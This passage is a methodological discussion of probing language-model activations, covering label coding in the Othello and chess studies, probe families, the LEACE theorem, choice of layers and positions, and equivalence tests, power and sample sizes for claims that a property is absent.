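To see why the labels matter so much, let *m* be +1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let *p* be +1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is. A disc is black exactly when *m* × *p* = +1, as in the earlier toy case of two matching coordinates. If the network stores *m* and *p* along separate directions, they determine the disc's colour, but no weighted sum can recover it. A probe with a hidden layer can combine the two, so part of its success on black and white came from computation in the probe itself.

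A different choice of positions would also have solved the problem. When Black is about to move, "mine" and "black" mean the same thing, so a linear probe trained only on those turns could have kept the original labels. The 2022 probes were trained on both players' turns together. A report should therefore say which positions were in each probe's training set, as well as which positions the researcher tested.

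In October 2026, Garg repeated the comparison on 1,000 new random games, choosing the layer on one set of games and scoring it once on another. With black/white/empty labels, the linear probe scored 0.745 and the nonlinear one 0.892 (95% interval 0.887 to 0.897). With mine/yours/empty labels, the linear probe scored 0.986. Garg also computed a baseline from who had placed each disc, ignoring all flips. It scored 0.80, higher than the linear probe with black/white/empty labels.

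Garg's nonlinear score of 0.892 is well below the 98% reported in the earlier papers, probably because Garg used only about 4,700 training positions per square. A nonlinear probe trained on the same positions with the relative labels reached 0.985. A more flexible probe seems able to compensate for poor label coding, but it needs more data.

The narrow null result from 2022 still holds, since linear probes read the black and white labels with only about 75% accuracy. Nanda and colleagues write that their results do not contradict the earlier ones. However, it was wrong to infer from the null result that the model has no linear representation of the board.

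There is also evidence that the model itself uses the relative coding. Nanda and colleagues added the probe's directions to the activations to change a disc's owner, then compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.10 errors per position, compared with 2.72 without the intervention. Some attention heads, the parts of the model that move information between tokens, attended only to the current player's moves or only to the opponent's. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu found linear board information in Othello models as small as one layer with one head.

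### The same pattern in chess

Karvonen (2024), in *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation*, trained small language models on chess games written as text. The probes classified each square as empty or as one of six kinds of piece in either colour, making 13 classes. A linear probe trained on every move with white/black labels was 86% accurate. Training separate probes for White's turns and Black's turns, which makes the labels relative to the player, gave 99.2% accuracy. The post doesn't specify the model or layer for the 86% figure, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the change in labels alone.

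The follow-up paper, *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024), used only separate probes for the two players. On 10,000 test games, the probes reached 99.6% accuracy on a 16-layer model and 99.1% on an 8-layer one. On networks with random weights, they reached about 75%.

A method trained without labels supports the same conclusion. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. One feature in the chess model responded when the player about to move had a knight on f3.

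Before claiming that a property is absent, a researcher should try other plausible ways the model could encode the same facts, and list every one tried. For the key stories, "Anna or Ben" and "first or second person named" are obvious candidates. A third, "the person who just acted, or the other one", is closer to the encoding that worked in the board games.

### Reading a number as a quantity or as a class

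Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, gave language models addition questions with numbers of two to ten digits, and trained linear regressions to predict the logarithm of each number. The predictions correlated strongly with the true values, but at every layer fewer than half were within 1% of them. A probe with 256 hidden units did no better. Zhu and colleagues suggested that the models might encode numbers in a more strongly nonlinear way, or might encode them imprecisely.

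Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, argued that the earlier probes were at fault. The vectors for number tokens follow wave-like patterns, so they built a probe that describes each integer by a set of sine and cosine values. The probe compares a vector with the pattern for every integer from 0 to 999 and picks the best match. It was almost perfectly accurate for most of the models they tested, even on numbers left out of its training. Its accuracy was zero on random vectors and shuffled embeddings.

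The sinusoidal probe's scores are still linear in the vector it reads, and the main change is in the target. Regression needs a single direction along which the logarithm of the number rises steadily, while the sinusoidal probe can use several repeating cycles. A larger general-purpose network had not helped Zhu and colleagues, so "we also tried a nonlinear probe" is less reassuring than it sounds.

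The two studies used different models and different numbers, and Kadlčík and colleagues probed only the input embeddings. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) filled part of this gap by comparing old and new probe types on every layer of six models, using numbers in ordinary sentences. The sinusoidal probes did best and exceeded 80% accuracy in all but two cases.

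Kadlčík and colleagues found that their probe, which relies on a wave pattern in number embeddings, did poorly on OLMo 2 32B, whose embeddings lack that pattern. Yet the model got only 0.05% of additions wrong. Someone who had tested only this model with only this probe could have wrongly reported that it has no precise representation of numbers.

### What each probe family can read

The simplest common probe, difference of means, averages the activations in each class and uses the difference between the averages as its direction, *w = μ₁ − μ₀*. It has nothing to tune and works with few examples, but it ignores how the activations vary within each class. Suppose the label *y* is +1 or −1, one coordinate holds *y + n*, and another holds *n*, where *n* is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 10. Only the first coordinate differs on average between the classes, so the probe uses only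 that coordinate and gets an AUC of about 0.56. Subtracting the second coordinate from the first recovers the label exactly, and logistic regression can learn to do this because it adjusts all the weights together to minimise prediction error.

"Linear" can describe more than one procedure. *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (2026) compared two methods of testing whether models encode relations linearly. One method missed relations that the other detected, and its results depended heavily on a setting the researcher has to choose.

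A network with a hidden layer can also combine features, as in Othello. But each of these probes reads one vector at a time, so it can fail if the relevant token varies from text to text. Attention pooling handles this by learning where to look. It learns a query vector *q*, gives each token *t* a weight, and classifies the weighted average:

*a_t = exp(q·h_t) / Σ_s exp(q·h_s)*

*score = w·(Σ_t a_t h_t) + b*

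In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) probed models that write out their reasoning before answering, to predict from part of that reasoning which of four options a model would choose. Linear probes on single tokens scored near chance across layers and positions. Attention probes succeeded, and in one of the models, DeepSeek-R1, they could read the answer from layers in the second half of the network. Boppana and colleagues explain that the model's expected answer changes at particular tokens, so a single token chosen arbitrarily doesn't reliably encode it.

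| Family | Settings to report | What a failure counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | Scaling of the activations, examples used for each mean | Separation along one direction |
| Logistic regression | Penalty and how it was chosen, scaling, class weights, whether the fit converged | A linear code for these labels |
| One hidden layer | Width, penalty, learning rate, stopping rule, number of random starts | Codes that a network of this size can learn from this much data |
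| Attention pooling | Tokens included, number of queries, random starts, lengths of text used in training | A linear code at tokens the query can pick out, or in their weighted average |

All the entries in the last column assume enough training data and an optimiser that found a good solution, which is why random starts matter. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) trains each attention probe from three starts and averages the scores. A negative report should also show the three scores separately, because even if two starts fail, one success is evidence that the signal is there.

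### Simple probes or the best-performing probe

Hewitt and Liang prefer selective probes, while Pimentel and colleagues prefer whichever probe scores highest. *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (Dimofte, Bau and colleagues, 2026) notes that the field has reached no consensus and reports both linear and nonlinear probes.

Much of this dispute doesn't matter for a negative claim. A suitable network with a hidden layer can implement any linear classifier, so if the best possible network cannot read the property, no linear probe can either. A network might still succeed where the best linear probe fails. Failure is therefore most informative when the probe family is large. Success is most informative when the family is small, because a large probe can learn the task itself, which makes its success hard to interpret.

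This reasoning applies to the best probe in each family, which training may not find. With little data, a large probe can overfit and miss a linear signal that logistic regression would detect. This is another reason to run both, and to claim absence only if both fail.

If the large probe succeeds where the linear one fails, the researcher can still claim that the property is not linearly readable under that coding. Running both probes on a random network helps to show whether the improvement comes from the model or the probe. In Othello, adding a hidden layer lowered the error by only one to three points on the random network but by up to about 20 points on the trained one, so the larger probe must have used something the model had learned. Researchers identified what that was only after changing the labels.

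There is no natural point at which a probe is strong enough, so it is useful to also check whether the model itself can give the answer. Boppana and colleagues cut the model's reasoning short and prompted it to answer at once, which lets it draw on the activations from every layer and all the earlier text. In the key stories, a researcher could stop after any sentence and ask the model who has the key. If it usually answers correctly, it is hard to defend the claim that it does not represent the holder, even if the probes score poorly. A wrong answer would be weaker evidence, since the model may hold information that the question fails to bring out.

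### When no linear probe can work

Belrose and colleagues (2023) prove in *LEACE* that no linear probe can achieve a lower expected loss than a constant predictor if and only if the average activation is the same in every class. This condition does not depend on the optimiser. The loss is cross-entropy, which logistic regression minimises, and a constant predictor gives the same probabilities for every activation.

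One direction of the proof is short. Take any linear predictor *η(h) = Wh + b* and any loss *L* that is convex, meaning that it curves upward or is straight. Within class *z*, the average loss is at least the loss at the average prediction:

*E[L(η(h), z) | z] ≥ L(η(μ_z), z)*

If every class has the same mean *μ*, the right-hand side uses the same prediction, *η(μ)*, for every class. A constant predictor could make that prediction without reading the activation, and would do at least as well as *η*. Conversely, if the means differ, adding a small linear term along the difference to the best constant predictor lowers the cross-entropy.

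The theorem explains the failure on black and white discs. Suppose a disc is equally likely to belong to either player, whoever is about to move. Then black and white discs are each "mine" half the time and "yours" half the time, so the two colours have the same average in the part of the activation that stores ownership.

A researcher can therefore test the class means directly instead of training a probe. In a sample the means will always differ a little, so the test needs a comparison, such as the distances obtained after shuffling the labels many times. The raw distance can miss a difference along a direction in which activations barely vary, so a better measure divides by the covariance within classes, *Σ*:

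*Δ² = (μ₁ − μ₀)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ₁ − μ₀)*

For two equally common classes, the R² of the best linear regression on the label is *Δ²/(4 + Δ²)*, which converts a margin stated in R² into a margin for the distance *Δ*. With 5,376 dimensions and 300 stories, *Σ* has no inverse, so the researcher must adjust it and report how. Finding no detectable difference is only a null result, and a claim of absence requires an upper bound on the distance.

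The theorem is about loss, and accuracy can behave differently. Suppose class A has the value −1 two-thirds of the time and +2 otherwise, while class B has +1 two-thirds of the time and −2 otherwise. Both means are zero, so no linear predictor beats a constant on cross-entropy, but the rule "B if positive" is right two-thirds of the time. A report that bases a negative claim on equal means should therefore state it in terms of loss. The theorem also does not rule out nonlinear codes.

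LEACE edits activations as little as possible so that the class means coincide. Running the full set of probes on an edited copy shows what the scores look like when there is no linear signal. Deleting only one probe's direction does not remove that signal. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) deleted such directions from small sequence models and retrained the probes. In one case, accuracy was 0.987 before the deletion and 0.988 after.

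This matters for claims that a model does not use a property. If deleting one direction leaves behaviour unchanged, the model may be using the same information from elsewhere. Jiang then deleted directions repeatedly until no linear probe beat chance. In two pretrained models, this removed 71% and 89% of task accuracy, while deleting the same number of random directions removed under 3%. Some representations that had looked irrelevant after the single deletion mattered a great deal.

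### Which layers

"Layer 12" can refer to different vectors in different software. Jiang points out that the standard output for one family of transformers lists the activations before each block, followed by a final entry that has gone through an extra normalisation step. In Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, each block returns its own output separately from the running total. Someone who saves only the running total is therefore one block behind, which makes a relative difference of 0.31 in the middle of the network and over 0.90 at either end. Researchers should therefore report exactly where in the computation they saved the activations.

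Many researchers probe only a middle layer, which works for some properties. Dimofte and colleagues probed two models for the next move of the agent each was steering through a grid, and in one model the probe's accuracy barely changed between layers 11 and 20. But *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the identity of the current token was hardest to read linearly in roughly the middle half of the network and became easier to read again in later layers.

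A layer chosen for one model may not suit another. In Karvonen's chess work, board-state probes were most accurate at layer 6 of the 8-layer model, but did not reach comparable accuracy until layer 12 of the 16-layer model. The best layer also depended on the property being probed, since probes for the players' skill did best at the final layer.

A full sweep over layers at one position needs only a few dozen probes, so there is seldom a good reason to leave layers out. Sweeping every position as well can take thousands, so most studies have to sample. If a researcher picks 60 layer-position pairs at random and the property is readable in at least 5% of all pairs, the chance of missing every readable pair is at most 4.6% (0.95 to the power of 60), assuming the probe never fails where the property is readable. But 5% of a 200-token prompt is ten tokens, so a random sample can easily miss a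 property stored at a single token.

### Which positions

The choice of token can matter more than the choice of layer. Dimofte and colleagues ranked positions without labels, by estimating from each activation how likely the model was to say words such as "left" or "up". Probes on the highest-ranked positions beat probes on random positions at every layer, by up to 25 percentage points in one model.

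Probes generally do better at later tokens, because the model has read more text by then. In *Monkey Jump* (2026), linear probes that predicted which task a text belonged to were 82–90% accurate at the final token of one layer and 47–57% accurate thirty tokens earlier. But the last token is not always best. Zhu and colleagues could decode an input number from any token after it, but the error was higher at the last one.

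A sample of positions should include the places most likely to hold the information. For the key stories, these are each mention of the key, each name, the end of each sentence and the last token. Adding some random tokens guards against a wrong guess about where the information is.

Researchers often pool tokens instead of choosing one, but "mean pooling" can mean either averaging the activations and scoring the result, or scoring every token and averaging the scores. The two are equivalent for a linear score but can differ for a network with a hidden layer. Averaging can also hide a signal that only a few tokens carry. *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories* (2025) found that probes on averaged activations did poorly, and that learned pooling weights were often concentrated on a single token.

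Pooling can change where a property appears to be. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) studied what happens to a concept when a prompt tells the model to suppress it. At the last token, the effect on probe scores appeared only briefly, in the early layers, but with mean pooling it lasted through almost the whole network. A study that probed only the last token in later layers could have reported that the concept was gone.

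Probes can also fail because the researcher trained them at one position and applied them at another. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) fitted directions at the last token, then scored every token and took the maximum, which lowered performance. The paper attributes the drop to a direction that does not transfer between positions, and adds that it did not try fitting directions across all tokens. Reporting this keeps readers from concluding that the other tokens lack the information.

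### Tabulating the cells

A report should give a score for every cell, in a table or a supplementary file. Each row should list the layer, the position or pooling rule, the label coding, the probe family and its settings, the numbers of training and test examples, and the score with its interval. If the researcher skipped a cell or its run crashed, the score should be left blank so that nobody mistakes it for a failure to decode the property.

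The count of variants tried should include those left out of the main text. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* omits one pooling method from its table, but reports that the method never beat the last token and includes it in the 18 comparisons covered by the statistical correction.

The best cell alone is a poor summary because, when many cells have nearly the same score, which one scores highest is partly luck. Jiang found the same problem when several layers had perfect scores and the "best layer" depended on how the software broke ties.

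### Many cells, and two kinds of claim

Suppose a researcher tests 100 cells on the 60 test stories, and no cell contains any signal. If the cells were independent, the best one would typically score about 66%, which is also the threshold set earlier for the key stories, so reporting the best cell's score as evidence of a signal is misleading. The usual remedies are to choose the cell on separate data, as Garg did, or to correct for the number of tests.

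For a negative claim, picking the highest score works against the researcher's conclusion. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) probes each layer for information about rules that fine-tuning has removed, and reports the largest test accuracy. This exaggerates how much remains. But if the largest score is low, every other score is at least as low. (Its probes train only on the rules that were kept, so a low score could also mean that the information has changed form.)

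Correcting for multiple tests is appropriate when a paper reports a discovery, but when it reports a null result, the correction makes real signals easier to miss. With 60 stories, a single cell needs 37 correct answers to beat chance at the 5% level. Dividing the 5% among 100 cells raises the requirement to 44. A probe with a true accuracy of 65% would meet the first threshold about 75% of the time, but the second only about 11% of the time.

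Claiming that a signal is absent everywhere requires a separate test. The researcher runs an equivalence test in each cell, trying to reject the hypothesis that the score is at or above the margin. Passing is evidence that any signal in that cell is too small to matter. The researcher may make the overall claim only if every cell passes, because one cell at or above the margin would make it false.

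Berger (1982) set out this rule, the intersection-union principle, in *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling*. In acceptance sampling, a buyer takes a batch of goods only if it meets every standard. The rule needs no correction for the number of cells. If the claim of absence is false, at least one cell has a score at or above the margin, and that cell passes its own test at most 5% of the time. The cells all pass together no more often than that one does, so the risk of a false claim of absence is also at most 5%.

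Requiring every cell to pass makes true claims of absence harder to establish. If each of 100 independent cells would pass 95% of the time, all of them would pass only 0.6% of the time. For all 100 to pass 90% of the time, each would need to pass 99.9% of the time. Real cells share the same test stories and neighbouring layers are similar, so the chance that all of them pass usually falls less than this, but a claim about many cells still needs a much larger test set than a claim about one.

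This gives researchers a reason to test fewer cells and so make a weaker claim, which readers may mistake for the stronger one. Researchers who tested five layers should claim absence only at those five. The same rule applies to probe families and label codings. The claim that "neither linear nor nonlinear probes can read the holder, under either coding" requires all four combinations of probe family and coding to pass in every cell.

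The exemption from correction no longer applies if the researcher looks at the results and keeps only the cells that passed. Suppose 70 of 100 cells pass and the report claims absence in those 70. Some of them may have passed by luck, so the claim needs either a correction or a fresh test set on which all 70 must pass again.

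## Sample sizes, confidence intervals and evidence of absence

Whether a low score is evidence of absence depends on the number of test items. Suppose a probe gets 53% of answers right on a balanced yes-or-no task, and the researcher has set the margin at 55%. With 200 test items, the true accuracy could plausibly be as high as 59%, so the result is inconclusive. With 2,000 items, it could plausibly be no higher than 54.8%, which is below the margin.

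These limits are one-sided 95% upper bounds. For a probe with observed accuracy *p* on *n* independent test items, a good approximation is

*upper bound = p + 1.645 × √(p(1 − p) / n)*.

The square root is the standard error, which measures how far the observed accuracy typically is from the true accuracy. A bound calculated this way lies above the true accuracy in about 95% of repeated experiments. An exact binomial bound is safer for very small test sets, or for accuracies near 0% or 100%.

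With 2,000 items, an accuracy of 53% is also significantly above chance (one-sided p = 0.004). The researcher can therefore report that the probe's accuracy is less than five points above chance, but not that there was no signal.

### Testing for absence

An ordinary significance test assumes there is no signal and checks whether the data would be surprising if that were true. With a small test set, the result is usually non-significant whether or not a signal exists. An equivalence test instead assumes that the signal is at least as large as a chosen margin. A small test set rarely provides enough evidence to reject that assumption, so a researcher can't establish absence by collecting very little data.

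*Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) explains a widely used equivalence test called two one-sided tests, or TOST. The researcher chooses a lower and an upper limit for differences too small to matter. One test tries to reject the hypothesis that the true difference lies below the lower limit, and the other tries to reject the hypothesis that it lies above the upper limit. Both tests reject at the 5% level exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between the limits.

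They illustrate this with heart rates in two groups of people, treating differences of up to three beats per minute as irrelevant. In a small sample, the ordinary test gives p = 0.28, which many papers would report as "no difference". But one of the two equivalence tests fails, so the data are inconclusive. In a much larger sample, the difference is still non-significant, but both equivalence tests succeed. In a third sample, the groups differ significantly and are also equivalent, because the difference is real but too small to matter. The probe that scored 53% on 2,000 items is like this third case.

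A claim that a probe cannot read a property needs only the upper test, because the claim requires ruling out true scores at or above the margin, not scores below chance. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, allows the same shortcut for a replication of a study in which exposure to organic food seemed to make moral judgements harsher. The original prediction was directional, so the replicators needed to reject only effects above the upper limit. In the probing example, the test against 55% gives p = 0.31 with 200 items and p = 0.04 with 2,000.

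A score well below chance still needs an explanation. If a probe is reliably 40% accurate, reversing its answers would make it 60% accurate, so something in the activations tracks the labels. The cause is often a systematic difference between the training and test sets, which the researcher should fix before claiming anything.

Isager and Fitzgerald (2024) combine the tests for meaningful and negligible effects in one procedure, three-sided testing, which shows whether an effect lies below, within or above the range of negligible values. Adding the ordinary comparison with chance gives five possible reports for a probe with a 55% margin:

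| Correct answers | Accuracy | 90% interval | What the researcher can report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 106 of 200 | 53% | 47.2–58.8% | Inconclusive |
| 114 of 200 | 57% | 51.2–62.8% | A signal, which may or may not reach the margin |
| 1,000 of 2,000 | 50% | 48.2–51.8% | No signal detected, and none as large as the margin |
| 1,060 of 2,000 | 53% | 51.2–54.8% | A signal smaller than the margin |
| 1,160 of 2,000 | 58% | 56.2–59.8% | A signal larger than the margin |

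The choice of test can change how many null results count as replicated. Pawel, Heyard and colleagues (2023) re-examined 15 null effects from a project that repeated cancer biology experiments in *Replication of "null results"*. The project had counted a replication as successful if both the original and the repeat were non-significant, and 11 of the 15 met that standard. Only four passed an equivalence test in both studies, even with a generous margin of 0.74 standard deviations, and the remaining 11 of the 15 were inconclusive. Pawel and colleagues point out that, under the project's rule, a team could almost guarantee success by repeating the experiment with a tiny sample.

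A Bayesian alternative is the Bayes factor, which compares how probable the data are if there is no effect with how probable they are if there is one, so it can support either conclusion. But the researcher has to specify which effect sizes are plausible, and the result can depend heavily on that choice. For the probe that got 106 of 200 items right, the data favour chance by about 5 to 1 if the alternative spreads the true accuracy evenly between 50% and 100%, but favour neither side if the range is 50% to 60%.

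With 1,060 of 2,000 right, both versions of the Bayes factor favour a signal, by about 2 to 1 and 10 to 1. They compare a signal with an accuracy of exactly 50%, while the equivalence test checks whether any signal is smaller than the margin, so the results do not conflict. A researcher who prefers Bayesian methods can instead report the probability that the accuracy is below 55%, along with the prior.

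### How much data a null result needs

A researcher planning a negative claim has to know how likely the equivalence test is to succeed if the signal is negligible. With a true accuracy of 50% and a margin of 55%, about 610 test items give an 80% chance of success. If the true accuracy is 53%, the same chance requires about 3,800 items, because the test has to distinguish 53% from 55%. The result in the 2,000-item example was therefore somewhat lucky, since a probe with a true accuracy of 53% would pass only about 56% of the time at that sample size.

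Halving the difference a study aims to rule out roughly quadruples the sample it needs. Lakens calculates that a study comparing the averages of two groups needs 429 people per group for 80% power to rule out a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, and 1,713 per group to rule out 0.1.

For studies that use AUC, the calculation starts with how much the score varies when there is no signal. AUC compares every positive example with every negative one, so *n₁* positive and *n₂* negative examples give *n₁n₂* pairs. Without a signal, each pair is a coin toss, with variance 1/4. But two pairs that share an example are not independent. The chance that one positive example outscores two given negative ones is 1/3, so the covariance is 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12. Each pair overlaps in this way with *n₁ + n₂ − 2* others, which gives

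*variance = [1/4 + (n₁ + n₂ − 2)/12] / (n₁n₂) = (n₁ + n₂ + 1) / (12n₁n₂)*.

The standard deviation is the square root, *√((n₁ + n₂ + 1) / (12n₁n₂))*. The formula is exact for a fixed probe, independent test examples and scores without ties. To detect a signal at the one-sided 5% level with 80% power, the true AUC must exceed 0.5 by about 1.645 + 0.842 = 2.49 standard deviations. The first number is the threshold for significance, and the second ensures that 80% of results clear it. This gives the minimum detectable effect:

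| Test examples per class | Standard deviation without a signal | Smallest AUC detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.058 | 0.64 |
| 500 | 0.018 | 0.55 |
| 5,000 | 0.006 | 0.51 |

The standard deviation of the AUC depends mostly on the size of the smaller class. It is 0.092 for a test set with 10 positive and 990 negative examples, which is higher than for a set with 50 of each, even though the first set is ten times as large. The formula also assumes no signal, so it is unsuitable for calculating an upper bound on an AUC well above 0.5. A researcher can instead estimate that bound by repeatedly resampling the test examples and recalculating the AUC.

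A null result should be reported with the minimum detectable effect. *Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information* (2026) does this when testing whether activations provide any information beyond a model's outputs. With 10,000 examples, one of its measures had 80% power to detect gains of about 0.003 to 0.005 nats, and the paper interprets failures to detect a gain only in light of that sensitivity.

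A null result is uninformative if the study could not reliably detect even the largest possible improvement. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) tested whether prompting AI agents to act strategically made market prices more accurate. For one set of questions, the smallest detectable change was 0.38 on the paper's error scale, but the total error was only 0.28. Even eliminating the error might have gone undetected, so the paper draws no conclusion for those questions. A probing study has the same problem if its minimum detectable effect is larger than the headroom between floor and ceiling.

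The minimum detectable effect describes the design, so it can't replace an upper bound calculated from the result. With 200 test items, the smallest accuracy detectable with 80% power is about 59%. A score of 111 out of 200 is not significantly above chance, but its upper bound is 61%, so it would be wrong to claim that the result excludes all accuracies above 59%. A design with 80% power also misses a signal of exactly the minimum detectable size one time in five.

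A low false-alarm rate doesn't guarantee good power. Braun's test for leaked questions estimates its baseline by splitting a reference set on a surface feature that the researcher chooses. In simulations where that feature was only loosely related to the real difference between the sets, power fell from 0.825 to 0.450, while false alarms stayed at or below 5%. Braun calls this failure benign because it leaves the method "blind, not wrong". That is reassuring for a researcher who reports a detection, but one who makes a negative claim has to show that the test could have detected an effect.

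### Why power from the observed effect adds nothing

Some papers calculate power after the experiment by assuming that the true effect equals the observed one. This "observed power" only restates the p-value. In a one-sided test at the 5% level, if the result is *z* standard errors above chance, then

*observed power = Φ(z − 1.645)*,

where *Φ(x)* is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*. A result exactly at the threshold has an observed power of 50%, and every non-significant result has less. The probe that got 106 of 200 right has *z* = 0.85 and an observed power of 21%, which was certain to look low once the p-value was 0.20. Pawel and colleagues, citing Hoenig and Heisey (2001), stress that readers need to know which assumed effect a power calculation used. For a negative claim, it should be the margin.

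Some researchers still calculate power retrospectively. *Capable but Careless* (2026), a study of whether AI agents leak private information, usefully reports that its main comparison could detect differences of 11.7 percentage points with 80% power. It also reports retrospective power above 0.997 for four large observed differences, but those values follow from the size of the differences relative to their standard errors.

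*JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark of how much prompt wording affects AI judges, makes the same mistake in a less visible way. It rightly warns that "a small estimate from an underpowered cell is not evidence of a small effect," but it counts a cell as underpowered if its minimum detectable effect exceeds the observed effect. By that rule, a cell with an estimate of exactly zero would be underpowered however much data it had. Comparing the minimum detectable effect with 0.02, the paper's threshold for a meaningful effect, would avoid the problem.

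### Enough test data but too little training data

A confidence interval from the test set describes the score of the probe that the researcher trained. To claim that linear probes can't read a property, the researcher needs to know how well the best linear probe would do, and a small training set may not be enough to find it. Testing a badly trained probe on more items only measures its score more precisely.

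A simple model shows how large the gap can be. Suppose two equally common classes have Gaussian activations in *d* dimensions, with variance 1 in every direction. Their means are a distance *s* apart. The ideal linear probe uses the true difference between the means, *μ*, as its direction and puts its boundary halfway between the means. Its accuracy is *Φ(s/2)*, which is 69% when *s* = 1.

Now suppose the researcher estimates the two means from *n* training examples, half from each class. Each coordinate of an estimated mean has an error variance of 2/*n*, so each coordinate of the estimated difference, *w*, has an error variance of 4/*n*. The errors point in random directions, so on average they leave the overlap with the true difference unchanged, at *w·μ ≈ s²*. But they make the vector longer, because all *d* errors contribute to its squared length:

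*|w|² ≈ s² + 4d/n*.

Along the direction of *w*, the class means are only *w·μ/|w|* apart. Halving that distance gives the approximate accuracy of the trained probe:

*accuracy ≈ Φ( s² / (2√(s² + 4d/n)) )*.

For activations with 4,096 dimensions, a common width for a medium-sized language model, the formula gives:

| Training examples | Accuracy when *s* = 1 | Accuracy when *s* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
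| 500 | 53% | 63% |
| 2,000 | 57% | 72% |
| 10,000 | 62% | 80% |
| 100,000 | 68% | 84% |
| Ideal probe | 69% | 84% |

A linear probe trained on 500 examples would therefore score about 53% on a property that an ideal linear probe could read with 69% accuracy. The probe in the example at the start had the same score, and testing it on 2,000 items put the upper confidence bound below the 55% margin. That bound is correct for the trained probe, but a much better linear probe may exist.

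The key stories have the same weakness. The probe got 32 of 60 test stories right, which gives an upper bound of about 64%. That is just below the 66% threshold set for the planned monitor, so this cell, taken alone, passes its equivalence test. But the researcher had trained the probe on 300 stories in 5,376 dimensions. Under the model above, a probe trained this way would score only about 64% even on a property that an ideal linear probe could read with 90% accuracy.

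### The model's limits and learning curves

The formula can be too pessimistic because real activations don't vary equally in all directions. The participation ratio, *(Σλ)²/Σλ²*, is one estimate of how many directions matter, where each *λ* is the variance along one principal direction. It equals *d* when all the variances are equal and approaches 1 when a single direction dominates. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) measured it in four language models whose activations have thousands of dimensions. The ratio was between about 9 and 15 at the token just before the reply, and several times higher at earlier tokens in the text of the request.

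If all the variation, including the signal, lay in 15 directions with equal variance, then 500 training examples would give an accuracy of 68% when *s* = 1, instead of 53%. But a small participation ratio doesn't guarantee that little data is enough, because the signal may lie in one of the many directions that contribute little variance. The formula describes a difference-of-means probe. Logistic regression can do better when the noise in different coordinates is correlated, and a penalty on large weights can help any linear probe. The model doesn't cover nonlinear codes.

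Researchers seldom know the quantities in the formula, so it is better to measure a learning curve. The researcher trains the same kind of probe on, say, 250, 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 examples, choosing the penalty afresh each time, and tests each probe on the same held-out set. If the score is still rising at the largest size, the null result may only reflect a shortage of training data. On a positive control in Sion's experiments, the score rose from 0.394 to 0.621 and then 0.752 as the training set grew from about 218 puzzles to 421 and 852, so stopping at the first size would have seriously underestimated the probe.

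A flat learning curve is weaker evidence of absence than it looks. In the 4,096-dimensional model with *s* = 1, increasing the training set from 100 to 500 examples raises accuracy only from 51.6% to 53.4%, a difference that would rarely be detectable with a test set of 200 items. The curve should therefore cover a wide range of training set sizes, and the researcher should plot the same curve for a property known to be present.

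An earlier paper, *On the data requirements of probing* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022), proposed a way to calculate the necessary amount of data from learning theory. It noted that common probing datasets ranged from hundreds of examples to more than 100,000, with no quantitative method for choosing a size. The proposed method starts with a small pilot comparison of two set-ups, such as two language models. The researcher puts half the observed difference in accuracy into a generalisation bound, a formula that limits how far a trained probe can fall short of the best one in its family. The researcher then solves the formula for the number of training examples.

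They checked the recommendations by simulation, repeatedly drawing test items and counting how often a standard statistical test found a difference between the two set-ups. Comparing BERT with simpler word vectors on verb tense required 4,096 test items, since 1,024 gave too little power. The corresponding training set had 16,384 examples, whereas the formula had recommended between about 158,000 and 4.6 million, depending on the pilot.

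The bound also contains a counting error. A logistic regression with *D* + 1 weights, each stored in 32 bits, has *(2³²)^(D+1)* possible settings, but Zhu and colleagues count only *2³² × (D+1)*. For 4,096 dimensions and 65,536 training examples, they report that a trained probe's accuracy is within 0.039 of the best. With the correct count, the limit is about 1.67, which is uninformative because two accuracies can't differ by more than 1. The power simulations don't depend on the bound and remain the useful part of the method.

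Their advice on small differences also needs changing for negative claims. They concluded that the comparison between a linear and a nonlinear probe had "collapsed", meaning there was no difference to find, when the two were still indistinguishable with about 16,400 test items. An upper bound on the difference would have shown which differences the data ruled out.

### When few inputs carry the property

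More data can't raise a probe's score above its ceiling, which may be low if most inputs contain nothing relevant to the property. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (Hai and Li, 2026) describes a social bias auditor who trains a probe to tell apart pairs of sentences such as "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor", and gets an AUC of 1.0. On ordinary text, where about 70% of sentences mention no demographic attribute, the same method gives 0.70. On a hundred sentences with even fewer mentions, it gives 0.55, which is indistinguishable from chance.

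In their model, a fraction *α* of inputs, called the purity, contains a demographic marker such as "man" or "woman". The activations of marked inputs form two Gaussian clusters separated by *s*, measured relative to the spread within a cluster. The other inputs lie midway between the clusters, and their labels are random. The highest possible AUC is then

*AUC = α²Φ(s/√2) + 2α(1 − α)Φ(s/(2√2)) + (1 − α)²/2*.

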